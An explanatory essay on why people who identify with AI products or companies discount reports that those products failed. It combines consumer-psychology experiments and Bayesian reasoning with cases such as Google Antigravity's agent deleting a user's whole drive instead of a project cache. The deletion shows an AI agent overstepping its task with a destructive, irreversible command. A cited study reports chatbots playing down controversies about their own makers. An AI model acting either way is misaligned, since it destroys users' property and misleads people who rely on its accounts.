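# How users, investors and employees discount reports that AI products they identify with have failed

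## What happens to a report that an AI product failed

Public knowledge of how AI products fail depends heavily on people who volunteer it. A failure report is any public or private statement that an AI product did something harmful, unsafe or markedly worse than promised. The first people to hear such a report are often the product's users and its maker's shareholders and staff. Many of them would rather the report were false, some because their money or job depends on the product's reputation, and others because they identify with the product. People identify with a product, model or company when they treat it as part of who they are, so that criticism of it feels like criticism of themselves. Discounting a failure report means giving it less weight than one would give the same evidence about a product one has no tie to. People discount both true and false reports, and this affects the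 databases that researchers and regulators later consult.

### From a wiped drive to a database entry

On 27 November 2025 a photographer and graphic designer in Greece asked an AI agent to clear a project's cache and lost the contents of his D: drive. The agent was part of Google Antigravity, a programming tool that Google had announced nine days earlier, in which a language model writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. He was using it to build a program that sorted his photographs by rating. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026), the agent ran the Windows command `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes a directory and everything in it (`/s`) without asking for confirmation (`/q`). The directory in the command was the root of the drive, `d:\`, instead of the project's folder.

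A user described on Reddit how Google Antigravity had wiped his entire drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him only as Tassos M, at his request, because he did not want his name permanently linked to something that could "become a controversy or conspiracy against Google."

A report like his can stop at any of several points. Someone has to notice the failure, blame the product rather than themselves, and decide to speak. Readers then have to believe the account and vote it up the page, and somebody who collects incidents has to record it. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided the early part of this path, for legal disputes, into naming, blaming and claiming. They argued that most injuries that never become disputes drop out early, and that naming may be the step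 that matters most. Shipyard workers with asbestosis, for example, had taken it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and they could not make a claim until they came to see the breathlessness as an injury. A user is unlikely to miss an emptied drive, but can easily miss a slight decline in a chatbot's arithmetic or put it down to a badly worded question.

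Other Reddit users were quick to put much of the blame on Tassos M, because he had run Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent execute commands without asking. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* recounts that some told him he should have kept backups or confined the agent to a container, a sealed-off part of the machine. He replied that nothing during setup had suggested such precautions, but accepted some of the responsibility. Felstiner and colleagues noted that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury and, if they do, less likely to voice a grievance. When forum users reliably tell victims that they brought the harm on themselves, they also teach future victims who read the thread to keep quiet.

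No one knows how many users keep quiet when AI products fail, but there are old figures for ordinary purchases. *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) drew on telephone interviews with 2,419 people in 34 American cities about 34 kinds of product and service. Respondents had taken some action on 39.7% of the problems they perceived. They had complained to the seller about 30.7% and had taken only 1.2% to a third party, such as a consumer office or a court. An incident database is a third party in this sense. These figures probably overstate how often people keep quiet about serious faults. *Complaint as a Problem Solving Mechanism* (1978) objected that the interviewers came from an activist consumer group and that their probing magnified very minor defects. Even so, respondents had voiced complaints about only 52% of the non-price problems they mentioned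 without prompting.

Once a report is public, readers have to decide how far it should move them. The quantity that governs this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In odds form,

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the agent erased this stranger's drive unasked. He then sees a post with screenshots and a long video, and judges that such a post is fifty times as likely if the agent did it as if it didn't. His odds become 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. If he is fond of Google and puts the ratio at five instead, the probability is about 5%. The numbers are invented, but the drop from fifty to five is discounting if he would have said fifty about a company he didn't care about. The usually suspected cause is motivated reasoning, in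 which a person's reasoning is influenced by the conclusion they want as well as by the wish to be accurate.

Tassos M posted the eleven-minute video partly to show that he was not a competitor making trouble through astroturfing or a sockpuppet account. Astroturfing is organised, usually paid, activity that its organisers present as the spontaneous opinion of independent people. A sockpuppet is an account that someone runs under a false identity so that one operator looks like many people. Both exist around AI products, so the suspicion is not absurd, but anyone can raise it against any stranger, and a lone victim has little to answer with except more evidence.

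Doubt about part of a report can also be correct. In July 2026 a user posted on Google's developer forum, under the title *CRITICAL BUG*, that Antigravity had wiped a C: drive when told to delete some working folders, and that decades of files were unrecoverable. People replied blaming whoever gave the agent full access, and the user then wrote that cloud copies had saved most of the material. The user also explained how an agent's constant requests for permission train people to click "approve", which is hard to reconcile with the original claim that the agent had acted without asking. A reader who doubted the total loss was right. Doubting the deletion as well would go too far, because the correction came from the reporter, and people inventing a disaster do not usually volunteer that it was smaller than they first said.

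Readers' votes on a site such as Reddit determine which posts stay in view, and therefore which ones journalists find. Tassos M's account reached several technology outlets within days, though the details changed along the way. Windows Central described the drive's contents as apparently gone for good, while The Register added that he had most of them on another drive. Google told The Register that it was aware of the report and investigating. Other accounts never leave the forum. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, David_Alves, a programmer, reports losing a drive to the tool for the second time in about two months. His opening post drew two likes. A reply on Google's behalf said that the team had escalated the matter and recommended the feedback button inside the product. That is sensible advice for getting a bug fixed, but outsiders can't count the reports sent that way.

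Two public collections recorded the November deletion. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers incidents automatically from news sources. Its entry, the OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), is dated 30 November and classes the event as harm to property. The AI Incident Database, which has human editors, created its entry on 28 March 2026, four months after the event, based on two press articles. In mid-2026 the database's page for the tool, the AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE*, still listed only that incident, although The Register had already reported that the tool had partly wiped multiple users' projects. Some of the shortfall comes from how the database groups cases. It lists those with the same causes, harms and system as "variants" of the first known case, and a variant needs no earlier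 report elsewhere. Any other incident does need one, so its inclusion depends on press coverage.

A single report doesn't show how many failures occurred, because nobody knows the reporting rate, the share of actual failures that get reported in a given place. One report of a deletion suggests about two deletions if the rate is one in two, and about a hundred if it is one in a hundred. Discounting lowers the rate wherever a product's admirers run the forum, so a product with devoted users can look safer than an equally faulty one whose users feel no loyalty. People who collect incidents therefore do better to look for an incident signal, a pattern in failure reports that is strong enough to justify an investigation but doesn't yet prove a fault. Several strangers describing the same mistaken deletion at the root of a drive might qualify.

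### Four ties that look alike

A person may defend a product against a failure report because he likes how it works, owns shares in the company that makes it, needs it to earn a living, or feels that an attack on it is an attack on him. These reasons often occur together and lead to similar forum posts, but they can be separated.

Tassos M, whose drive Antigravity deleted, is the closest example here of someone who identifies with a company while being dissatisfied with its product. He told The Register that he was not trying to criticise Google and did not expect to use Antigravity again. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* noted that he still loved Google and used all its products. Loving a company is weaker than treating it as part of oneself, so the case is only suggestive. But nothing in it suggests that he owned Google shares or depended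 on the tool for his livelihood.

Satisfaction is contentment with how the product performs. Another user in the forum thread that David_Alves began had used Antigravity happily for about two months until one of his drives began losing files. His good opinion depended on the product's performance and ended when it failed, and he concluded that the company needed to improve its security.

David_Alves himself depended on the app but showed no affection for it. An investor was paying him to write the project that the agent deleted, and he feared he would lose that support and with it the chance to work from home. He called the app "not safe at all". People can also depend on a chatbot for company while getting very little satisfaction from it. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed posts from two Reddit communities about harm from AI in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from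 User Discourse*. They summarise one by a socially isolated person who had been hooked on a chatbot for about a year. A disgusting reply from the bot left this user full of guilt and shame and wanting to stop.

A stake is what a person stands to gain or lose, in money, work or access, from what others believe about a product. David_Alves was desperate, but he has no obvious stake in Antigravity by this definition, because his income depends on whether the tool works and not on what the public thinks of it. Someone who has never opened Antigravity but whose pension fund holds shares in Google's parent company does have a stake, because they could lose money if the public thinks badly of it. Some people also gain when a failure report is believed, such as a trader who has bet on the share price falling, or a rival firm. This is why Tassos M worried about looking like a rival.

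The kinds of ties people have to a product need to be distinguished because different things should change each one. A financial stake ends when an investor sells the shares, and satisfaction ends after a bad experience, often within an hour. Identification can outlast both the stake and the satisfaction. Users who depend on a product may complain bitterly about it while being unable to leave it.

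Users may also identify with a particular AI product rather than with the company that makes it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, siding with one of OpenAI's products against OpenAI. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the protest led the company to temporarily restore the older model for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of relational attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 402 of them. Only 93 of those also showed dependence on the model for practical work.

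The protesters, who were attached to GPT-4o, also reported that its replacement, GPT-5, was less creative and unreliable for complex professional tasks. People loyal to GPT-4o have a motive to write such reports, and perhaps to overstate them, whereas loyalty to OpenAI would be a reason to discount them. A person who "identifies with ChatGPT" could therefore be biased in either direction.

### What users, investors and employees can see

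Users see the product at work on real tasks, in conditions that nobody at the company thought to test. In August and early September 2025, many users of Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, complained that its answers had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that they were right and that the faults had gone unnoticed inside the company for too long. But users cannot see how the product works internally, or how many others have the same trouble.

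Employees on the right team can look at both. When complaints about Claude returned in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers could immediately confirm that the servers running the model were unaffected, which no customer could check. In the Antigravity case, the record of what the agent executed and why would establish far more than the agent's apology, which is only text that a language model produced afterward in answer to an accusing question.

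Investors see less of the product than users and employees do, but large holders of a private company's shares may get revenue and customer figures that users and most staff never see. A fault bad enough to drive customers away can show up in those figures, though investors can't tell from them what the fault is.

### Safety failures and losses of quality

A safety failure harms or endangers someone or something. A loss of quality means that the product does its job worse than before, or worse than its maker promised. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction. A "safe" system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, while a "valid and reliable" one fulfils its purpose and keeps performing correctly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, sorted Reddit discussion of seven chatbots by NIST's categories and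 found that users reported problems of validity and reliability most often. Some failures fit both categories. The OECD's entry lists the Antigravity deletion as harm to property, while an automatic classifier at the AI Incident Database put it under "lack of capability or robustness".

Losses of quality are harder to report convincingly than obvious faults. Best and Andreasen separated manifest problems, such as a broken or missing item, from matters of judgment, such as poor workmanship or design. Of the problems respondents raised unprompted, they had complained about 66.1% of the manifest ones and 42.2% of the judgmental ones. When one household took back clothes that had fallen apart, the shop said the children might have ripped them. Similarly, people who say a chatbot has got worse are told that they are writing bad prompts.

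These complaints about declining quality are more useful for studying discounting than reports of wiped drives, which each involve one event on one machine that outsiders may never fully understand. A decline in quality can affect thousands of people for weeks, while believers and doubters take positions in dated public posts. The maker can later check its records and establish what changed, so it is possible to see who was right. For example, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described complaints about Claude on 14 April, and later that month Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three separate changes in its products.

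A company has a stake in how reports that its product failed are judged, so its admissions, which go against its interest, deserve more trust than its denials. A single complaint often contains one claim that the company admits and another that it denies. Anthropic agreed that responses had worsened for some users but denied that it ever degrades its models on purpose. The users who said responses had worsened were right, but those who said this was deliberate have so far had only Anthropic's word that it wasn't.

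## How identification changes the weight given to bad news

A devoted user of Claude and someone who has never tried it can read the same complaint about it and form different opinions, even if both are honest and careful. Psychologists have a detailed account of how this happens, and marketing researchers have tested parts of it by showing customers bad news about companies they liked. After fairly bad news, loyal customers in these experiments usually still thought better of the company than other people did. Very bad news removed the difference, and in some studies loyal customers turned against the company more strongly than anyone else.

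### Reasoning toward a wanted conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, separated two kinds of motive that affect how people reason. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Many people have both goals at once. A manager deciding whether to give an AI agent access to the company's files has an accuracy goal, because a mistake in either direction will hurt him. A fan who reads that the agent has deleted somebody's files may have the directional goal of finding that the agent wasn't at fault.

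Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving participants more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one answer more attractive, for example by telling them that they will have to justify their judgments to others. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, participants with these goals thought in more complex ways and relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The instruction reduced bias only when people received it before they saw the evidence, and not when they received it between seeing the evidence and giving their verdict. If the same holds on a forum, a moderator who asks members to be fair to a victim after they have read his post is probably too late. Wanting to be accurate does not always help. In one experiment, irrelevant details influenced people more when they expected to have to justify their predictions.

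Directional goals work through ordinary reasoning. People who want to believe something search memory for facts and rules that support it, and combine them into new beliefs if those aren't enough. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and work out theories about why their personality suits them to study. They then accept the conclusion if they can make a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that what they wanted to believe affected which memories they recalled, or that with a different wish they could have made the opposite case.

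A Claude user who reads that Claude has got worse at programming might recall the dozen tasks it did well for him that week, the beginners he knows who write vague prompts, and an earlier scare that proved unfounded. These memories may all be correct, but he was wrong not to also try to recall the two tasks he had to redo.

The need for a defensible case also limits what people can persuade themselves of. Kunda wrote that people believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits", and often have to accept conclusions they dislike. A fan can easily dispute a vague complaint that a chatbot has become lazy. He will find it much harder to dispute a log of the command that emptied a drive, and he can hardly dispute an admission by the maker. So loyal users are likely to discount most heavily the losses of quality that are hardest to prove.

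Critics in the 1970s objected that the results of such experiments could be explained without any motive, because people might find the flattering conclusion more plausible given what they already believed. The objection also applies to AI products, since a user with a year of good experience has good Bayesian grounds for doubting a stranger's complaint.

Some of the clearest evidence that people's wishes affect how readily they accept bad news comes from *Motivated Skepticism*, a 1992 paper by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* relays the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of their experiments. Ditto and Lopez told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed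 colour. Some were told that a change meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Participants for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result.

Decision Science News also describes another experiment, in which participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. They could stop whenever they felt sure. When they liked the student, they kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say about him, but when they disliked him, they stopped after a few.

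A loyal user who applies this stricter standard to a failure report may seem careful. He asks for the logs, the version number, the exact prompt and a video, which are all reasonable requests. The bias is visible only by comparison with the evidence he would accept for a similar failure in a rival's product. Neither he nor other readers, who rarely see him judge both products, can easily tell his motivated doubts from ordinary rigour.

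Dan Kahan of Yale Law School, whose account of motivated reasoning Mooney reposted in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, studied a form of it that he called identity-protective cognition. People tend to accept or reject factual claims in line with the groups they belong to, because dissent could damage their standing there. Kahan applied this mainly to political disputes such as the one over climate change, where a voter can lose friends by disagreeing with them, even though his being wrong has no effect on the climate. Someone who uses an AI agent every day has more reason to be accurate than someone who only argues about it online, because he may lose his own files if he wrongly believes the agent is safe. But any one reported fault poses little risk to him, while accepting the report would annoy other forum members immediately.

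### Loyal customers and moderately bad news

Marketing researchers distinguish identification with a brand from commitment, which is the wish to keep up a good relationship with it. A person can be committed to a brand of running shoe without seeing it as part of who they are. Ahluwalia, Burnkrant and Unnava (2000) studied commitment to shoe brands in *Consumer Response to Negative Publicity*. Highly committed customers argued against negative publicity, which reduced its effect, while less committed customers gave it more weight.

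The same researchers compared two ways a company can answer bad news. Einwiller, Fedorikhin and colleagues (2006) summarise the result in *Enough Is Enough! When Identification No Longer Prevents Negative Corporate Associations*. Committed customers responded better to an answer that made the news less useful for choosing between brands, while weakly committed customers responded better to one that disputed the news itself. Similarly, "every model makes things up" should reassure a fan of ChatGPT more than a newcomer, who would care more about whether the reported fabrication happened.

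Einwiller and colleagues then tested the effect of identification. They recruited 210 shoppers at a mall in San Diego and asked them to imagine inheriting $50,000 that was invested with a fictitious company called Conscience Funds. The shoppers read a one-page flier about the company's policy of investing only in socially responsible businesses, then rated eight statements such as "Conscience Funds shares my values". The researchers divided the shoppers at the middle score into 104 weak identifiers and 106 strong ones. Finally, each shopper read one of three invented newspaper articles, in which the company's earnings ranked 82nd, 117th or last among 163 funds.

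The shoppers rated their attitude to the company on an eleven-point scale, on which higher numbers are more favourable:

| Earnings in the article | Weak identifiers | Strong identifiers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (82nd of 163) | 5.78 | 8.48 | 2.70 |
| Poor (117th) | 4.99 | 6.65 | 1.66 |
| Worst (last) | 2.72 | 3.19 | 0.47 |

In a study by Einwiller and colleagues, strong identifiers still liked the company better than weak identifiers did after reading an article about poor earnings, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. After the article about the worst earnings, the gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from chance with roughly 35 people in each group. Willingness to keep or add to the investment followed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that identification protects a company from moderately bad news but not from extremely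 bad news.

The table supports this conclusion less firmly than it seems to. Strong identifiers who read about poor earnings rated the company 1.83 points lower than strong identifiers who read about average ones. Among weak identifiers, the difference was only 0.79 points, so strong identifiers' opinions depended more on the news. Strong identifiers still rated the company higher than weak identifiers did after reading about poor earnings, but this doesn't show that they gave the news little weight, because they may have started with a higher opinion of the company.

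The shoppers' ratings of the article itself are better evidence of discounting. On a scale from −5 to +5, weak identifiers rated the company's depiction in the article about poor earnings at −2.35, while strong identifiers rated it at −1.25. Both groups rated the depiction in the article about the worst earnings near −3.5. Strong identifiers apparently read the moderately bad article as milder than it was, or at least as milder than weak identifiers did.

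The shoppers also wrote down their thoughts. One strong identifier who had read about the poor earnings thought it a "Good idea to stay with it if I want to support ethical companies." This person didn't dispute the poor earnings but was willing to give up some money for ethics. Someone who keeps using a chatbot after a bad report may be making the same kind of trade. If so, researchers who measure only whether people stay with a product will overestimate how many disbelieve the report.

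Two later studies measured how much attitudes changed, which largely avoids the problem of people starting with different attitudes. Liu, Wang and Wu (2010), in *Moderators of the negativity effect*, studied reactions to publicity about a retailer. After moderately negative publicity, commitment, identification and consumers' sensitivity to how companies treat society all affected how much attitudes changed. After extremely negative publicity, the buffering effects of all three disappeared, and attitudes changed significantly among all consumers.

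In *Countering accusations with inoculation*, Einwiller and Johar (2013) used a real accusation against an electronics discounter, that it advertised bargains without keeping enough of them in stock. Members of an online consumer panel rated the shop and, ten days later, read the accusation in what they took to be a newspaper article. The researchers compared the quarter of people who identified most with the shop and the quarter who identified least. Those who identified most kept their good opinion of it without any help from the company. They found the article about as credible and objective as the others did, so it seems that loyal customers can ignore a report without judging it false.

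The most identified quarter in this study began at 3.6 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint. Few people feel that a discount electronics shop is part of who they are, but even this modest attachment was enough to change the weight given to bad news. Attachment to an AI model that someone talks to every evening is presumably often stronger.

Einwiller and Johar used the term "disidentifiers" for people who define themselves partly by their distance from a company. They expected disidentifiers to enjoy an accusation against the company and pass it on. When a retailer's advertisement mentioned the criticism and answered it beforehand, disidentifiers believed the later accusation less and were less eager to spread it. AI companies have disidentifiers too, and someone who is proud of never having used ChatGPT has a reason to give too much weight to a report that it failed.

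### When loyal customers react more harshly

Germann, Grewal and Srivastava (2014), in *Product Recalls and the Moderating Role of Brand Commitment*, found that strong commitment softened consumers' negative responses to low-severity recalls but made responses to high-severity recalls more negative. According to Penn State's *Brand loyalty not always a benefit, study finds*, high severity meant that the product could cause serious injury or death. The researchers suggested that committed customers expect more of a brand and may see a serious recall as a "breach of contract". They used a laboratory experiment and an event study, a method that usually tracks how a company's share price moves around an announcement.

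Assimilation-contrast theory would explain the reversal. People tend to underestimate the gap when an event falls slightly short of their expectations and exaggerate it when the event falls far short. *Essays on marketing's role during firm crises* applied this theory and found the same reversal for brand equity, the extra value a product gets from a well-regarded name. The result is so close to that of Germann and colleagues that it may not be independent confirmation.

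It is unclear why the San Diego shoppers showed no such reversal. The news may not have been bad enough, since the fund's worst result lost only imaginary money, while a faulty product can kill someone. The scale also left strong identifiers little room to be harsher than the rest, because weak identifiers who had read the worst news already rated their willingness to invest at 1.74, and the lowest possible rating was 1.

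How people react to bad news depends on what it is about as well as how bad it is. In an experiment by Dass and Byun, students read about a Starbucks recall that was serious or minor, involved a core or a secondary product, and was the fault of the company or of a supplier. The researchers measured commitment beforehand and again a week after the recall scenario, and later repeated the study with Nike. According to the executive summary of *An investigation of the effects of product recalls*, committed customers were more disappointed than others when the recall involved a core product, so they might forgive a faulty Starbucks mug more easily than contaminated coffee.

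*When CSR-based identification backfires* (Einwiller, Lis and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar idea to why people identify with a company. Some identify with it because it is good at what it does, and others because it behaves responsibly toward society. Across two studies, people who identified strongly with a company for its social responsibility reacted more harshly than others to bad publicity about that responsibility. They felt betrayed, stopped identifying with the company and intended to oppose it. The 2006 fund experiment could not have shown this, because its bad news was about earnings and the shoppers had identified with the fund's ethics.

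### A company that supporters value for safety

Anthropic has presented itself since its founding as concerned above all with AI safety, and some of its supporters admire it for that reason. If they behave like the people in the 2019 studies, they should stay calm about a complaint that Claude has become worse at programming, unless the decline is very large, because the complaint is about the company's ability. A credible report that Anthropic had hidden a dangerous test result would undermine their reason for admiring it, so they should react more harshly than people who never cared about the company, and some should become active opponents.

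Many safety failures fall between these two examples. Suppose an agent made by a safety-minded company deletes a customer's files. Preventing such accidents takes technical skill, but the company has also promised society that it will work to prevent them. Supporters who treat the deletion as a technical lapse have little reason to feel betrayed. They may even take it as support for the company's view that AI is dangerous, and if the company published the failure itself, they may admire its honesty. Motivated reasoning can therefore affect how people classify a report even when they accept every fact in it. Supporters will find it hardest to explain away a failure that breaks a specific written promise.

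Supporters who admire a different AI company for releasing powerful models quickly should show the reverse pattern, being fairly relaxed about a moderate safety failure but furious about a weak new model. The same unsafe behaviour could then draw louder complaints from a careful company's supporters than from a careless one's, and ranking the two companies' safety by the volume of complaints would put them in the wrong order.

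These predictions extend results about consumer brands to a new kind of company, and they apply only once supporters believe the report, because people can't feel betrayed by something they think never happened. If supporters of a safety-minded company find a report especially painful, they also have an especially strong motive to doubt it. Betrayal should therefore come late and suddenly, after an admission or a leaked document, rather than building steadily as complaints accumulate.

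### The forms that discounting takes

People who want to give a failure report less weight can do so in several ways, and all of them are sometimes justified.

People who identify with a product can doubt the source of bad news about it, which lets them dismiss the whole report whatever its details. The photographer whose drive Antigravity erased feared that readers would do this. The consumer experiments provide less evidence for doubting the source than for any other form of discounting, because the experimenters usually attributed the bad news to a respectable newspaper, which is much harder to doubt than an anonymous post about a chatbot.

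People who identify with an AI product can blame the user when it fails, as the Reddit commenters did when they pointed out that the photographer had switched on Turbo mode. People with no tie to the brand don't necessarily blame the user first. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. Their average blame ratings were 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. However, the user's request was innocent, and participants would presumably have blamed him more if it had been less careful.

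Experience with AI also affects whom people blame. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) put some of the blame on the human in every scenario they saw, and the more knowledgeable users often blamed poor prompting. One thought that the person "did not give clear parameters on what exactly she was looking for". Experts may say this because they know how much a prompt matters, or because it flatters their own skill. Either way, a forum of experienced users could blame victims heavily even if nobody there identified with the product or company.

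People usually blame the company more and the consumer less when a product crisis is severe. Silvera, Laufer and colleagues (2010) found this pattern in *The Antecedents and Consequences of Defensive Attributions in Product-Harm Crises*, and it was clearer for unfamiliar brands. Someone harmed by ChatGPT may therefore find it harder to escape blame than someone harmed in the same way by an obscure app.

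Companies can encourage people to blame the user. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (2025) found that companies that denied responsibility for a chatbot's failure and blamed outside causes, such as consumers misusing the technology, significantly reduced the damage to their reputation when they also expressed empathy. If an AI company responds to a failure report this way, its fans can repeat the explanation in later online discussions.

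People who identify with a product can minimise the harm it does. A fan may call an invented legal citation a small slip. It is minor to someone who checks every citation, but a lawyer who doesn't may lose his case. Similarly, shoppers in the fund experiment who identified strongly read the article about poor earnings as milder than other shoppers did.

People who identify with a product can compare it with a worse rival. If a user posts that Claude has deleted a folder, a fan may reply that Gemini would have deleted the whole drive. This may be true, and could help someone choosing between the two, but it has no bearing on whether Claude deleted the folder. The shoe experiments suggest that committed customers find such answers particularly satisfying, because they can stand by their choice of brand without disputing any facts.

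People who identify with an AI product can also say that the fault is already fixed, or soon will be. If someone complains that a chatbot got a sum wrong, a fan may reply that the latest version gets it right. This excuse is easier to make for software than for shoes, because a company can replace a model overnight and yesterday's fault may be impossible to reproduce. But anyone who says a fault has been fixed admits that it existed, so people who collect incidents should still record it, even if the fix is real.

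A commenter may use several of these arguments in one reply, including ones that conflict. For example, they may say that the post is fake and that the user should have kept a backup anyway. This inconsistency is a better sign of motivated reasoning than any one of the arguments alone, because someone trying to find out what happened would have to choose between them.

People can also discount their own bad experiences before telling anyone about them. *Intentional or Designed?* cites research in which consumers were less inclined to spread negative word of mouth after a failure by an AI service than after one by a human service. Their sense of connection to the AI was one influence. If this holds for chatbots in general, people who are attached to a chatbot report fewer of its failures, and even readers who weigh reports fairly will not see the missing ones.

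### From shoes and funds to chatbots

The experiments on identification and commitment used shoes, coffee, an invented investment fund and ordinary shops. For *When negative news fails to deter* (2026), Xue, Zhang and Zhang surveyed Toyota consumers in China and received 189 valid responses. Respondents who trusted the brand more perceived less risk and were more willing to buy, and their attachment to the brand affected the role of perceived risk in the link between trust and willingness to buy. The survey can't show whether attachment reduced perceived risk or whether people who saw little risk became attached.

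The severity threshold most deserves a test on AI products because several studies of other goods agree on this finding. Deciding what counts as severe is difficult, however. Everyone can see that last place out of 163 is worse than 117th, but AI users disagree about whether a chatbot that encourages a delusion has a minor flaw or a deadly one. Loyal users will keep discounting a failure they place below the threshold, and their loyalty may influence where they place it.

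Most of the experiments also presented one piece of bad news about one company. Einwiller and colleagues suspected in 2006 that repeated bad news would weaken identification and leave a company more vulnerable. People who follow AI closely read about a new failure almost every week. They may gradually lose their attachment, or get used to the reports and stop reacting. We can't tell which from the fund experiment.

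The AI studies of 2025 and 2026 described above cover related questions, such as whom people blame and which replies limit the damage to a company's reputation. A direct test would measure how strongly people identify with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, randomly assign them to mild or severe failure reports, and show each person the same reports about a rival. It should record whether people believe the report separately from whether they keep using the product, because the investor who stayed for ethical reasons would otherwise look like someone in denial.

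People can ask an AI product about its own maker, which they can't do with shoes or funds. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that created them more than controversies about other companies. The researchers scored the models' answers on their tone, whether they left out unfavourable facts, whether they treated the news as inaccurate, and whether they advised against a boycott. A reader with no loyalty to a company could therefore discount a report about it because he asked the company's chatbot whether the report was true.

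## Telling motivated discounting from reasonable doubt

A programmer who has used Claude every working day for a year reads a stranger's post saying that it has become useless, and he doesn't believe it. He may be protecting a product he identifies with. He may also be right to doubt the post, since he has seen far more of Claude's work than the one bad session the stranger describes. He would write the same reply in either case, so to show that his doubt is motivated, a critic would need to know how he treats similar reports about other products.

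A user's year of experience is evidence, but its strength depends on the fault being reported. If the fault would spoil one working day in a hundred, the chance of getting through 300 working days without meeting it is about 5%, so an untroubled year is a strong reason to think the fault wasn't there. If the fault erases a user's drive once in 100,000 working days, he would have a 99.7% chance of an untroubled year even with the fault present, so he learns almost nothing about it from that year. Long-standing users therefore have good grounds to doubt reports of common faults but not of rare disasters, though they may feel equally sure about both. Their experience also goes out of date when the company replaces the model.

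Readers can also have good grounds to distrust a source. The account that posted the complaint may be a day old, or its owner may have raised false alarms before. If a reader would doubt a complaint about any product for these reasons, doubting one about his favourite isn't motivated discounting.

### What a wave of complaints is worth

The earlier calculation about the deleted drive used Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule gives these two grounds for doubt separate places. For a fault F and evidence E, its odds form is

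P(F | E) / P(not F | E) = P(F) / P(not F) × P(E | F) / P(E | not F).

The vertical bar means "given that". The first fraction after the equals sign is the prior odds, meaning the odds of a fault before the evidence. The programmer's year of experience belongs there. Any distrust of the source belongs in the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 9 correspond to a probability of 1 in 10.

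A reader can give a report its full weight and still think the fault is unlikely. If a report is four times as likely to appear when the fault is real as when it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 4), someone who thought the fault was 50% likely should end at 80%, and someone who thought it was 10% likely should end at about 31%. They disagree even though they gave the report the same weight, so an observer who knows only a person's final opinion can't tell how much weight that person gave the report.

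The invented numbers below give a baseline for working out the effect of a suspected smear campaign. Suppose the prior chance of a real fault in a chatbot is 10%. A fault produces a wave of complaints with probability 0.8. Without a fault, a wave still appears with probability 0.2, because users have bad weeks and copy each other. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a wave of complaints raises the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31%.

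Let *a* be the chance that somebody is running a campaign that would produce the wave with or without a fault. The wave then appears with probability *a* + 0.8(1 − *a*) if there is a fault, and *a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) if there isn't.

| Chance of a campaign (*a*) | Wave if there is a fault | Wave if there is no fault | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 31% |
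| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 1.95 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% |

At most, suspicion justifies disregarding the complaints. A reader who is certain that they are a campaign should return to the 10% estimate he held before they began. If he becomes more confident in the product than he was then, he has made a mistake, unless he thinks campaigns are more likely when the product is sound.

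For the wave of complaints to lower his belief that the chatbot is faulty, he would have to think campaigns much more likely against a sound chatbot than a faulty one. Even if nobody ever campaigned against a faulty chatbot, the chance of a campaign against a sound one would have to exceed 75%. That is a strange thing to believe about most products. A rival can damage a chatbot's reputation more easily by pointing to a real fault, so campaigns may well be more likely when the complaints are true.

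A reader can also conclude that a campaign is probably under way and still take the complaints as evidence of a fault. If he put the chance of a campaign at 30% before the wave of complaints, he should put it at about 62% afterwards, and his belief in the fault should rise from 10% to 18%. Suspecting a campaign therefore doesn't settle whether the chatbot has a fault. The right starting value for *a* depends on how often such suspicions have proved correct in the past, not on how much the complaints irritate the reader.

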